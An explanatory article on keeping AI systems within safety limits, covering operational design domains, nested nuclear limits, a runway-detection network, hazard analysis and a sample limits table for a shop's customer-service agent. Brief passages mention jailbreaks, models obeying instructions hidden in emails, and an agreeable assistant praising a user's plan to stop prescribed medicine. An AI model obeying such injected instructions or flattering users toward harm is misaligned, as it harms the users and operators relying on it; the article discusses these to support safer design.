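# Keeping AI systems within safety limits: setting the limits, mitigating risk and protecting users

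## What it means for an AI system to operate within safety limits

An AI system operates within safety limits when it stays within the conditions and actions that people have set for it, and when the harm still possible within those limits is low enough to accept. For example, a driverless taxi may carry passengers only on certain streets and only in good weather, and a chat assistant may answer questions about chemistry but refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. There must also be a plan for what happens when the system reaches a limit.

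Most of the vocabulary of safety limits comes from safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the discipline to around 1950 and to the risks of space flight and some military technology. Early safety engineers studied failures, such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating out of control. In the 1980s engineers began to extend these methods to software. More recently they have had to deal with autonomous machines, which can hurt people even when everything works as the designers intended. It is much less clear how far the same methods apply to an AI system that will attempt almost any task.

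### Safety under defined conditions

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, gives a standard definition of safety. It says that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took this from a 2022 specification by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, but the wording is older. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online systems engineering handbook, gives nearly the same sentence from a 1998 software standard. The 1998 version defines safety as an "expectation" that the system will not lead to such a state, which seems right because people can't observe safety directly, as they can accidents, and have to infer it from evidence.

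The phrase about defined conditions makes every safety claim conditional, so nobody can check a maker's claim that a system is safe unless the maker names the conditions. Examining the system alone is not enough. McDermid and colleagues give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may step in any direction, so its makers need to limit the force it can apply on contact. In a factory, the people most at risk are the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

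The definition also depends heavily on which conditions the developer chooses. A developer can make almost any system count as safe by defining the conditions narrowly enough, and may never test for an important condition they forgot to include. Engineers therefore write the conditions down in a list called the operational design domain (ODD).

### Harm, hazard, risk and safe state

A syringe pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, can illustrate the remaining terms. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, such as a patient suffering an overdose. A *hazard* is a state of the system or its surroundings that could lead to harm, such as the pump running at the wrong rate. Engineers distinguish a hazard from its causes and consequences, since a sticking valve might cause the wrong rate and a nurse might correct it before the patient is harmed. *Risk*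 combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, which is also how NIST uses the word. A fault that delays a dose by a minute every month may carry less risk than one that kills a patient once in ten years.

*Mitigations* are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a second flow sensor or an alarm on a drug pump. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once all mitigations are in place, such as the chance that both sensors fail together. The *safe state* is the condition a system moves to when it can no longer stay within its limits. For the pump, this might mean stopping and sounding the alarm, but stopping is unsafe for a patient whose heart depends on the drug.

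The ISO/IEC wording mentions neither risk nor acceptability, and a literal reader could take it to mean that nothing dangerous may ever happen under the stated conditions. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, instead proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is closer to engineering practice, since engineers can rarely remove all risk. It also makes a safety claim depend on someone's judgement of what is acceptable, as well as on the stated conditions. Habli regards that judgement as social rather than technical, because it depends on who finds the risk unacceptable and what else is at stake for them.

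### How older industries nest their limits

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have several limits, one inside another, so that people or machines respond well before conditions become dangerous. The clearest statement of this approach for reactors in the United States is *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), a federal regulation that sets a different consequence for each layer outside the normal range.

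| Layer | What it is | What follows when the plant passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | The values at which the plant runs from day to day | Ordinary controls and operators correct the drift |
| Operating limit ("limiting condition for operation") | The least equipment and performance with which the plant can run safely | The operator shuts the reactor down or takes a remedial action that the plant's specifications permit |
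| Trip setting ("limiting safety system setting") | The value at which automatic protection acts | Protection acts by itself; if it does not work as it should, the operator must step in and report the failure |
| Safety limit | A value that protects a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity | The operator shuts the reactor down, notifies the regulator, finds the cause, and may not restart without permission |

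The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Advanced Passive 1000 (AP1000) Generic Technical Specification Traveler (GTST)* (2014), a template for the operating rules of one reactor design, shows how a safety limit relates to the pressures a system is designed and tested for. The cooling system has a design pressure of 2,485 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The engineering code for pressure vessels lets the pressure rise 10% above that during a disturbance, which puts the safety limit at 2,733.5. Before any fuel goes in, engineers test the components at 125% of design pressure, or about 3,106, so the safety limit is well below a pressure the components have already withstood. An automatic trip and a set of safety valves act early enough to keep the pressure from reaching the limit. Under NRC specifications for emergency equipment, technicians also set the instruments a little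 conservatively to cover measurement errors such as drift between calibrations. The difference between the trip setting and the safety limit is the safety margin.

When engineers calculate whether the trip and the valves are enough, they assume that the ordinary pressure controls contribute nothing. Sprays, bypass systems and level controls would normally help, but the trip and the valves have to work even if those controls have already failed.

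The numbers are less absolute than they look. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, they come from the plant's safety analysis. If the analysis used a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit. A limit is therefore the end of the range that somebody has analysed. Some limits also allow some chance of failure. The AP1000 criteria require a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod will not reach the point where a film of steam forms around it and cooling drops sharply. Limits can also change during operation. The maximum temperature allowed at the centre of the fuel starts at 5,080°F and falls as the fuel is used up.

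The correct response to exceeding a safety limit also depends on the circumstances. If the AP1000's pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, the operators have an hour to bring it back within the limit and shut down. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to reduce the pressure, because the vessel may be colder and its metal less able to stretch. The template does not require them to cool the plant further in that case, since uneven temperatures would add to the stress. Similarly, under 10 CFR 50.36, operators of fuel reprocessing plants need not shut down if doing so would reduce the margin of safety.

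Chemical plants use a looser version of the same scheme. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, calls for employers to set their own limits, beyond which a process counts as "upset", and to estimate what would happen if it kept running beyond them. The operating instructions give the pressure limits and temperature ranges, the relevant alarms, and what to do in an upset. Startup and shutdown need separate values because a process that is still warming up is meant to be outside its normal range.

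A safety limit presupposes a measurable quantity whose connection with harm is understood. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes nuclear plants as largely closed systems with clear thresholds for failure and well-understood causes, and current AI systems as often unpredictable, largely opaque and tied into many other systems. A reactor engineer can say what happens to steel at a given pressure, but it is far from clear what the corresponding variable would be for a conversation with an AI system.

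### What a claim of "within limits" has to show

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for developers of automated road vehicles, sets out three things that a developer has to demonstrate separately. The vehicle must operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing control back to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk, such as a stop at the roadside. A developer who cannot demonstrate safe operation within the defined conditions has to narrow them and try again.

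No part of operating within safety limits can make up for the lack of another. Hawkins mentions cameras that work poorly when bright sun strikes them at a low angle. A car with such cameras might drive faultlessly at every other time of day, but its passengers are still at risk at sunset if nothing on board detects the glare. They are not much safer if the car detects the glare but has no safe way to stop or hand over control.

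The same test applies to a vision system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that draws a box around the runway in images taken from an aircraft on approach. The complete landing system would then work out the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image. The written conditions are fairly strict: the runway has distinctive markings, only one runway matches the aircraft's current approach, nothing hides any part of the runway, and the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog or rain.

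Showing that this system is safe inside its conditions is already difficult, because neural networks sometimes fail on images much like the ones they learned from, and often report high confidence when they do. Detecting when those conditions no longer hold is harder than in a reactor, where a pressure gauge works independently of whatever is heating the water. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network against which to check its answer. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can confirm that the aircraft is in the right place and at the right angle, but not that the air is clear. The images in the study came with no record of weather or light, so the study's check on the written conditions covered only position and angle. An aircraft a mile from the runway cannot stop, so to reach a safe state the system can withhold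 its estimate, and the pilots then have to land by other means or climb away.

A public chat assistant that runs on a large language model may have no defined operating conditions to stay within. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context for general-purpose AI. Businesses that build on such a model often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. Developers can still limit the assistant's actions, meaning what it may and may not say or do. Detecting a breach then means recognising, from text alone, that a question about chemistry has become a request for a weapon, or that a user who began by asking about homework is now in despair. Refusal is probably a safe state when the request is for a weapon, but a bare refusal may well make things worse for a person in despair, much as stopping a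 pump does for a patient who needs the drug it delivers.

### Which harms count as safety

So far, harm has meant roughly what it means to a reactor engineer. Many people who work on AI use the word "safety" much more broadly, and Fearnley and Habli trace how this happened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how concepts of harm expand over time. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to include milder cases and horizontally when it expands to include new kinds of cases. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include behavior among adults at work and people online.

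Their comparison uses the usual baseline in safety engineering: unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means bodily injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. They argue that the meaning of AI safety has crept beyond this baseline both vertically and horizontally. Vertically, researchers now include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, pointing to studies that link chatbot use with distress, over-dependence and loneliness. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, but does not define that term. Horizontally, AI safety now also covers systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software and damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, the possibility that a future AI system escapes control and destroys or permanently cripples civilisation.

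Fearnley and Habli do not say whether widening the concept of safety is an improvement. They expect a wider concept to make risk assessments more complete and to push developers to state exactly which harms they have considered. The drawbacks they report include disputes within the field and a loss of meaning. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine OSHA being responsible for workplace discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries. Another drawback is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

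On the narrower task of setting limits, the critics have a point, because a limit needs something to measure and a value beyond which people agree to act. It is hard to see what value would protect democracy. But the old baseline fits chat assistants badly, because they operate no machinery and many of the harms they are most likely to do to their own users are psychological. Fearnley and Habli add that an effect most people would shrug off can be serious for a vulnerable user, and that a system that adapts to each person may find such weaknesses more readily than a conventional product would. It therefore seems reasonable to include psychological harm where somebody can say what it consists of and how severe it is.

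Regulators can also address a wider range of harms without calling them all safety. A draft European standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights" and so treats the three as separate. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels.

### Judging the use or judging the model

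A second disagreement is about what to assess. McDermid and colleagues call the traditional approach "downstream" safety, in which engineers take a system in its context of use, ask what hazards could arise there, and trace the causes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have taken an "upstream" approach. They test the model itself, before its use is decided, for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. In the frameworks that McDermid and colleagues examined, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied extra safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of such abilities.

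The authors are safety engineers at the University of York, as are Hawkins and Habli, and they clearly think context is indispensable. Part of their case comes from experience. The car industry's main safety standard lets a supplier analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. One of the authors advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor, which a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and both front wheels. Covering all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

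McDermid and colleagues also compare figures from the two fields. Traditional industries may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while tests of language models have reported that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, succeed tens of percent of the time. These figures measure different things, because the first counts dangerous failures in service and the second counts successful attempts to break the model, most of which injure nobody. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptability of such results depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out.

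Some dangers do not depend on where an AI system is used. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they can run it anywhere without the developer's safeguards. McDermid and colleagues compare such cases to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Engineers analyse that failure separately because the damage extends across the aircraft's systems. A coastguard can judge an AI tool that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to judge whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. McDermid and colleagues would give that work to national AI regulators.

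They would like findings about the model to feed into the analysis of each use, though they regard a systematic method for doing this with general-purpose models as a research problem. Developers already know that models tend to do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. Engineers moving a driverless car from France to Germany, for example, could therefore ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car still recognises them from far enough away. Doing this systematically is easier to imagine for the runway detector, whose engineers know what an approach looks like, than for a chat assistant, whose users can change what they use it for at any moment.

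## Specifying the conditions a system may operate in

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines it as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function" (reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ODDs can differ a good deal. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the examples of a slow shuttle that might drive fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that might drive only on four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

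The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of this wording in its definition, which Dario and colleagues quote, but applied it to a smaller unit, the "AI/ML constituent". This is the part of an aircraft system that contains the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. SAE's conditions describe a car's surroundings, whereas EASA's have to make sense for a component that may receive only camera images.

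### Writing the document

To write an operational design domain (ODD), engineers choose the attributes that matter, give each one a range, state what is excluded, and say how to measure each attribute while the system is running.

For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) sorts the attributes into three groups. Environmental attributes lie outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or dust. Operational attributes describe the aircraft itself, such as altitude, speed and angle. System health covers whether the function has to keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. This group is probably the easiest to forget, because engineers tend to picture the system working.

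Setting a range for each attribute is not enough, because some combinations are impossible or dangerous even when each value is fine by itself. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the list of attributes and ranges from the relations between them. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the permitted ranges include a speed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet, but an aircraft cannot have both at once because no runway is that high.

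In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found a subtler relation between height difference and time to closest approach in a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. If two aircraft are a minute from their closest approach, any height difference within the system's range of 1,500 feet could still turn into a conflict, but with a few seconds left, only a small difference could.

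Many ODDs are weakest in measurement. EASA expects an applicant to show that testing has covered the whole ODD, but Stefani and colleagues remark that an ODD is often "a mere list", and nobody can work out what share of "bad weather" a test has covered. The usual remedy is to replace words with quantities. For example, Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing times of day with ranges of light level. Even a seemingly simple condition such as "dry" needs a measurable definition. An hour after a storm, a rain sensor on the windscreen will report dry weather when the road may still be wet, so the engineers need to decide whether "dry" refers to the air or the road surface.

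### The runway detector's conditions

The runway detector described earlier has one of the more complete published ODDs. Dario and colleagues based it on *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Six of the ODD's conditions are numerical ranges, which together describe a cone of space leading down to the runway and the angles at which the aircraft may fly through it.

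| Attribute | Permitted | What could check it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite positioning |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° below horizontal | Satellite positioning |
| Lateral path angle | Within 4° either side | Satellite positioning |
| Roll and yaw | Within 10° either way | Motion sensors |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Motion sensors |
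| Runway | Distinctive markings, fully visible, and no second runway whose cone also contains the aircraft | Airport maps for the markings and neighbouring runways; nothing simple for visibility |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather | Weather reports, in part |

Three nautical miles from the runway, the 4° limit allows the aircraft nearly 390 metres to either side, and the permitted heights run from roughly 210 to 370 metres. At the near end, about 150 metres from the runway, the aircraft has only about 10 metres on each side. The condition about a second runway can exclude approaches at many large airports, because the cone is almost 780 metres wide at three nautical miles and their parallel runways are closer together than that, so an aircraft could be inside two cones at once. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a later version of the image collection,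 extends the ODD to airports with several runways. It also tightens the approach cone, divides it into segments, and labels runways as inside the ODD or inside an "extended" one.

Dario and colleagues then checked the training images against the six ranges. Of the 12,212 images, 7,868 (64%) were inside them. They discarded the other 4,344 and trained the detector on the rest. The check left out weather and light, so the share of images that met every written condition could be lower than 64%.

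This result is surprising because Cappi and colleagues had used the collection to demonstrate how to match data to an ODD. Dario and colleagues take it as a sign of how hard it is to work with one definition throughout. Writing an ODD does not ensure that the data match it, so somebody has to check the data image by image. Dario and colleagues could do this only because each image came with the aircraft's position and angles, and many collections of photographs or text have no similar information.

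The extra images would not necessarily have made the detector worse. Kaakai and colleagues allow engineers to design a model for a wider domain than the system needs, to make it more robust. The bigger danger is in testing. If a third of the test images fall outside the written conditions, the average score no longer measures how well the detector works inside them, and its makers claim it is safe only under those conditions.

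### Conditions for the system and conditions for the model

"Clear daylight" describes conditions outside the aircraft, but the detector receives only pixels. An aircraft can meet every condition in the table while a dirty lens or badly focused camera gives the model an image unlike any in its training data. Checking the aircraft's position will not catch this, because the position is correct.

Cappi and colleagues translate the system's operating conditions into properties of the image. Given the aircraft's position and angles, geometry determines where the runway should appear in the image. For the other conditions, they identify the visible features that people use to recognise a runway and turn them into requirements that someone can check in each image.

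Developers can never fully translate an aircraft's operational design domain (ODD) into an ODD for the model's inputs. As Dario and colleagues point out, engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, so they have the model learn from examples instead. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a runway, for instance. The ODD for the inputs will therefore always be less precise than the aircraft's, and a careful developer will state both and say where the link between them is weak.

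Kaakai and colleagues pass operating conditions down from one layer of the design to the next. In their example, the aircraft's designers assign the take-off phase to a machine-learning constituent, which must cover speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up. The constituent must still accept the lower altitudes, because some airports are below sea level. It has to detect these altitudes and avoid using the model there, for instance by switching to a conventional function. If the engineers had written a single operational design domain (ODD) for both the constituent and the model, they would have had to exclude those airports or use the model at altitudes where it had too little training data.

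### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the operational design domain (ODD) early in development, before they have much data. For an old system, or one whose surroundings depend on something as complex as weather, they may not know the range of each operating condition, let alone how the conditions relate to each other. Christensen and colleagues propose inferring the ODD from records of the system's operation.

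They treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Each point $i$ gives any new condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

so that three nearby points that each give 0.5 produce a total of 0.875. A condition counts as inside the ODD when its total reaches a threshold. The developers set the threshold with recordings they have kept aside, choosing for example the value at which 10% of genuine conditions would be wrongly excluded. If they also have examples of conditions known to be outside, the method shrinks the influence of the nearest recorded points until those examples score low enough.

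Christensen and colleagues tried this on the two parts of a collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the part that handles horizontal ones. They already knew the true ODD, so they could compare the results with it on a million test points. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But at the 10% threshold, the method recognised only 59% of the valid vertical conditions and 46% of the horizontal ones, because the recordings included no states from large parts of the true ODD. The 10% figure applies only to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

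These errors are mostly on the cautious side. A simpler method draws the smallest shape without dents around all the data, so it also includes every hole in the data. When the researchers removed one region of the vertical data and tested points from it, the simpler method wrongly accepted 55% of them, while their own method wrongly accepted 4%. Their method's error rate fell to about 0.6% once they supplied points from the region as known exclusions.

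A more basic weakness, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds conditions where data are dense, which may not be conditions where operation is safe. If drivers regularly speed on a certain bend, the ODD will include speeding on that bend. Derived conditions therefore seem most useful as a check on an expert's draft. Where the two disagree, either the draft or the recordings are missing something.

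### General-purpose models

A standard for automated driving, summarised in iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, treats the operational design domain (ODD) of a fully automated car as unlimited because the car can operate everywhere. The ODD of a general-purpose language model is nearly unlimited, and an unlimited ODD gives testers no defined conditions to check the system against.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that this makes the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate, because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation authorities approve a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise have developers assess each intended use of a model separately, with an ODD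 made up of five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses and any human meant to supervise it
- the "vector", meaning the data, model, software or interface through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing power

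Assessors consider the categories in combination and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training images left out part of the population. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier could miss a cancer on darker skin.

This works well as a prompt for finding hazards, but it is less clearly an ODD in SAE's sense. A self-driving car can be restricted to motorways, but a classifier should not be restricted to people of certain races, so race is instead a reason to check that the classifier works for everybody. Khlaaf's categories also have no ranges, so a developer could fill in all five and still not know when to stop the system.

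In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) agrees with Khlaaf that safety depends on context but is far more pessimistic about general-purpose models. Dobbe draws on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so programmers can keep adding functions until the system is too complex for people to understand. When problems appear, companies under commercial pressure tend to add another layer of software rather than change the design. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case, since even their developers can't explain how they work, and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would use a simpler model or no AI model at all. If Dobbe is right, Khlaaf's remedy has a serious problem, because restricting the conditions a model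 may operate in does not make the model itself less general.

Other researchers would start with the model itself, as in the "upstream" approach described earlier. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, to which Dobbe was responding, defines the safety of an AI system mainly in terms of avoiding harmful outputs. There is a good case for this approach too, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will not stay within an ODD, and a weakness in one model can spread to every product that businesses build on it.

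A developer can test whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon without knowing who will deploy the model, so Khlaaf's claim is too strong if it means that nothing can be assessed without an ODD. But the claim holds for most everyday harms. An error rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable for recommending films but not for doses of medicine, so a developer can't judge whether the rate is acceptable by testing the model alone.

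Engineers write operational design domains (ODDs) for cars even though, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges, nobody can list every situation a car might meet. They can do this because an ODD sets boundaries without specifying every situation within them, so the variety of situations is also a weaker objection than it seems. Language models are harder because their job changes as well as their surroundings, but once a business fixes the job, it can start to write boundaries.

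Dobbe's preference for simpler tools does not fit well with one of Dobbe's own examples. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation uses them safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A general-purpose model could be used in a similar way if something outside it catches its mistakes. Dobbe's preference seems right when there is no such check, as when a patient immediately acts on a chatbot's advice.

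Testing a model can't replace an operational design domain (ODD). *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet, and that no set of defences will stop every determined attacker. Test results are most useful for deciding what the ODD should allow. If they show that a model tends to obey instructions hidden in emails, a business using it should not let it read customers' emails.

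### A sample ODD for a customer-service agent

Agents are AI systems that use software tools to act on someone's behalf. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that they are especially well suited to work whose conditions nobody can list in advance, provided that people can supervise, review and override them. An agent's operational design domain (ODD) therefore has to rely more on limits to what the agent may do than on predictions of what it will encounter.

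A system may be able to do something it is not permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can drive down a crowded hospital corridor but is barred by hospital policy from doing so at certain hours. The paper therefore includes authorisation and social rules, as well as physical conditions, in the operational design domain (ODD). For agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) says designers need to settle what information and tools the model can use, what evidence and checks are required of it, and how to stop unsafe or uncertain actions.

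An online shop that sells household appliances might write the following for an agent that answers its customers. The figures are only illustrative.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | How the shop checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adult customers signed in to their own accounts | Anyone not signed in; staff using it for other work | Login and account records |
| Subjects | Orders, deliveries, returns, normal use of products | Mains wiring, gas, opening an appliance, medical or legal advice | Software labels each message; staff read 200 conversations a week |
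| Languages | English and Spanish | All others | Language detector, which is unreliable on very short messages |
| Data | The customer's own orders from the past two years; product manuals | Card numbers, other customers' records | Database permissions and access log |
| Tools | Search orders and manuals; book a return; issue a refund after looking up the order | Web browsing, sending email, running code, changing passwords | List of connected tools and log of their use |
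| Spending without approval | Refunds up to $50 each, $100 per customer a month and $2,000 a day in all | Any purchase; any refund over $300 | Running totals in the payment system |
| Actions needing an employee's approval | Refunds above the limits for unapproved spending, up to $300; a new delivery address; cancelling a dispatched order | The same actions without approval | Approval recorded with the order |
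| System health | Order data under ten minutes old; an employee free to take over; a model version the shop has tested | Database failure, no staff on duty, an untested version | Automatic check every minute |

The daily spending total matters more than the limit on each refund, because many small payments can drain an account as surely as one large one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also drain the account. The address rule is needed because a thief who has got into someone's account could change the address and then ask for a lost parcel to be replaced, even though each request is harmless on its own.

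The shop can rely on some rows more than others. If the shop enforces the spending limit outside the model, software can count dollars exactly and refuse a payment whatever the model has written. Deciding whether a message is about wiring requires interpreting language, and the software that labels messages will sometimes get it wrong. A spending limit won't help when that happens, because bad wiring advice can injure a customer without the agent using any tool. The shop should put most of its testing into the wiring row, and if the results are poor, it could have the agent answer product questions only by showing pages from the manual.

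### Common errors

Vague wording is the most common fault, and even the runway ODD has some. Its last condition requires "optimal landing conditions" and gives fog and rain as examples of what to avoid, but two engineers could disagree about haze at dusk. Specifying a minimum visibility in metres and a minimum height of the sun would resolve most of these disagreements. A phrase such as "appropriate requests" is similarly vague in an agent's ODD.

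Some conditions are clear, but nobody can measure them while the system is in use. For example, a shop might want its AI agent to serve only customers who aren't upset, but it can't directly measure whether a customer is upset. It can look for a substitute, such as certain words or repeated complaints, and test how often the substitute fails. Otherwise, it should accept that upset customers will use the agent and design for them.

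A missing attribute is worse, because nothing appears to be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function whose ODD lists only altitude and speed. In air warmer than the training data covered, the function responds to an aircraft at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 as it should respond to one at Mach 0.225. Both values are within their ranges, so a monitor that checks the listed attributes raises no alarm. Engineers usually discover such gaps in testing or from service records. The ODD's writers can reduce them by looking for attributes that stayed constant throughout the training data, since these are easy to leave off the list.

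Systems also tend to be used outside the conditions the document specifies. The take-off function has an upper limit of Mach 0.4, but Kaakai and colleagues note that heavier aircraft, such as cargo planes, can often exceed it, and their example reaches perhaps Mach 0.5. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo planes and should have written that down, or they overlooked a requirement. An agent's use can expand faster, and the change can be harder to notice. A manager connects one more tool before a holiday sale, or staff start using the agent to draft replies to suppliers. Each change may be sensible, but the shop's tests no longer cover what the agent does. The ODD should therefore name a person who must approve any new tool, group of users or purpose, and who decides which tests to repeat beforehand.

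## Identifying hazards and deciding what risk is acceptable

Once engineers have written down the conditions a system is built for, they look for what could go wrong within those conditions and decide how much of the resulting risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the estimates with the criteria. Choosing the criteria early matters because a company that waits for the results can pick criteria its product already meets.

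### Finding the hazards

Engineers often look for hazards by asking how each part of a system could do something other than what it is meant to do. Chemical engineers do this in a hazard and operability study, where a team applies a fixed list of words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", to each pipe and vessel. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team works out what would happen to the reaction. The list is useful because people otherwise tend to think only of failures they have seen before.

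The same words also apply to a chat assistant. Suppose parents ask it how much fever medicine to give a child. Under "no", the assistant refuses and the parent guesses. Under "more", it gives too high a dose. Under "less", it gives too low a dose, so the fever persists and the parent may give a second dose too soon. Under "late", it relies on outdated guidance.

Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and traces its causes downwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. At each level, analysts ask whether any one cause is enough by itself (an OR gate) or several must occur together (an AND gate).

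A child receives an overdose on the assistant's advice only if the assistant states too high a dose, any software that checks its answers misses the error, and the parent gives the dose without noticing. An AND gate joins these three causes. An OR gate joins the possible causes of the wrong dose, because any one of them could produce it. The model might misremember the dose, or look up the leaflet for a stronger syrup. The parent might type the child's weight as 44, meaning pounds, and the model might read it as kilograms, which would more than double the dose.

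Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant overstates one dose in 1,000, the checking software misses one such error in ten, and one parent in five fails to notice. If these events are independent, one conversation in 50,000 ends in an overdose. But if the checking software is another language model trained on much the same text, it may well make the same mistake. If it missed six errors in ten, the rate would rise to about one in 8,300. Engineers therefore look for common causes that could defeat several protections at once.

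A fault tree can miss hazards that involve no fault. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers cases such as a working camera that mistakes a picture on a lorry for the road ahead. An assistant that correctly answers a poisoner's question hasn't malfunctioned either. One trained to be agreeable may be doing roughly what its training rewarded when it praises a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Many of the most serious hazards of a chat assistant probably involve no malfunction, so a team that looks only for malfunctions will overlook them.

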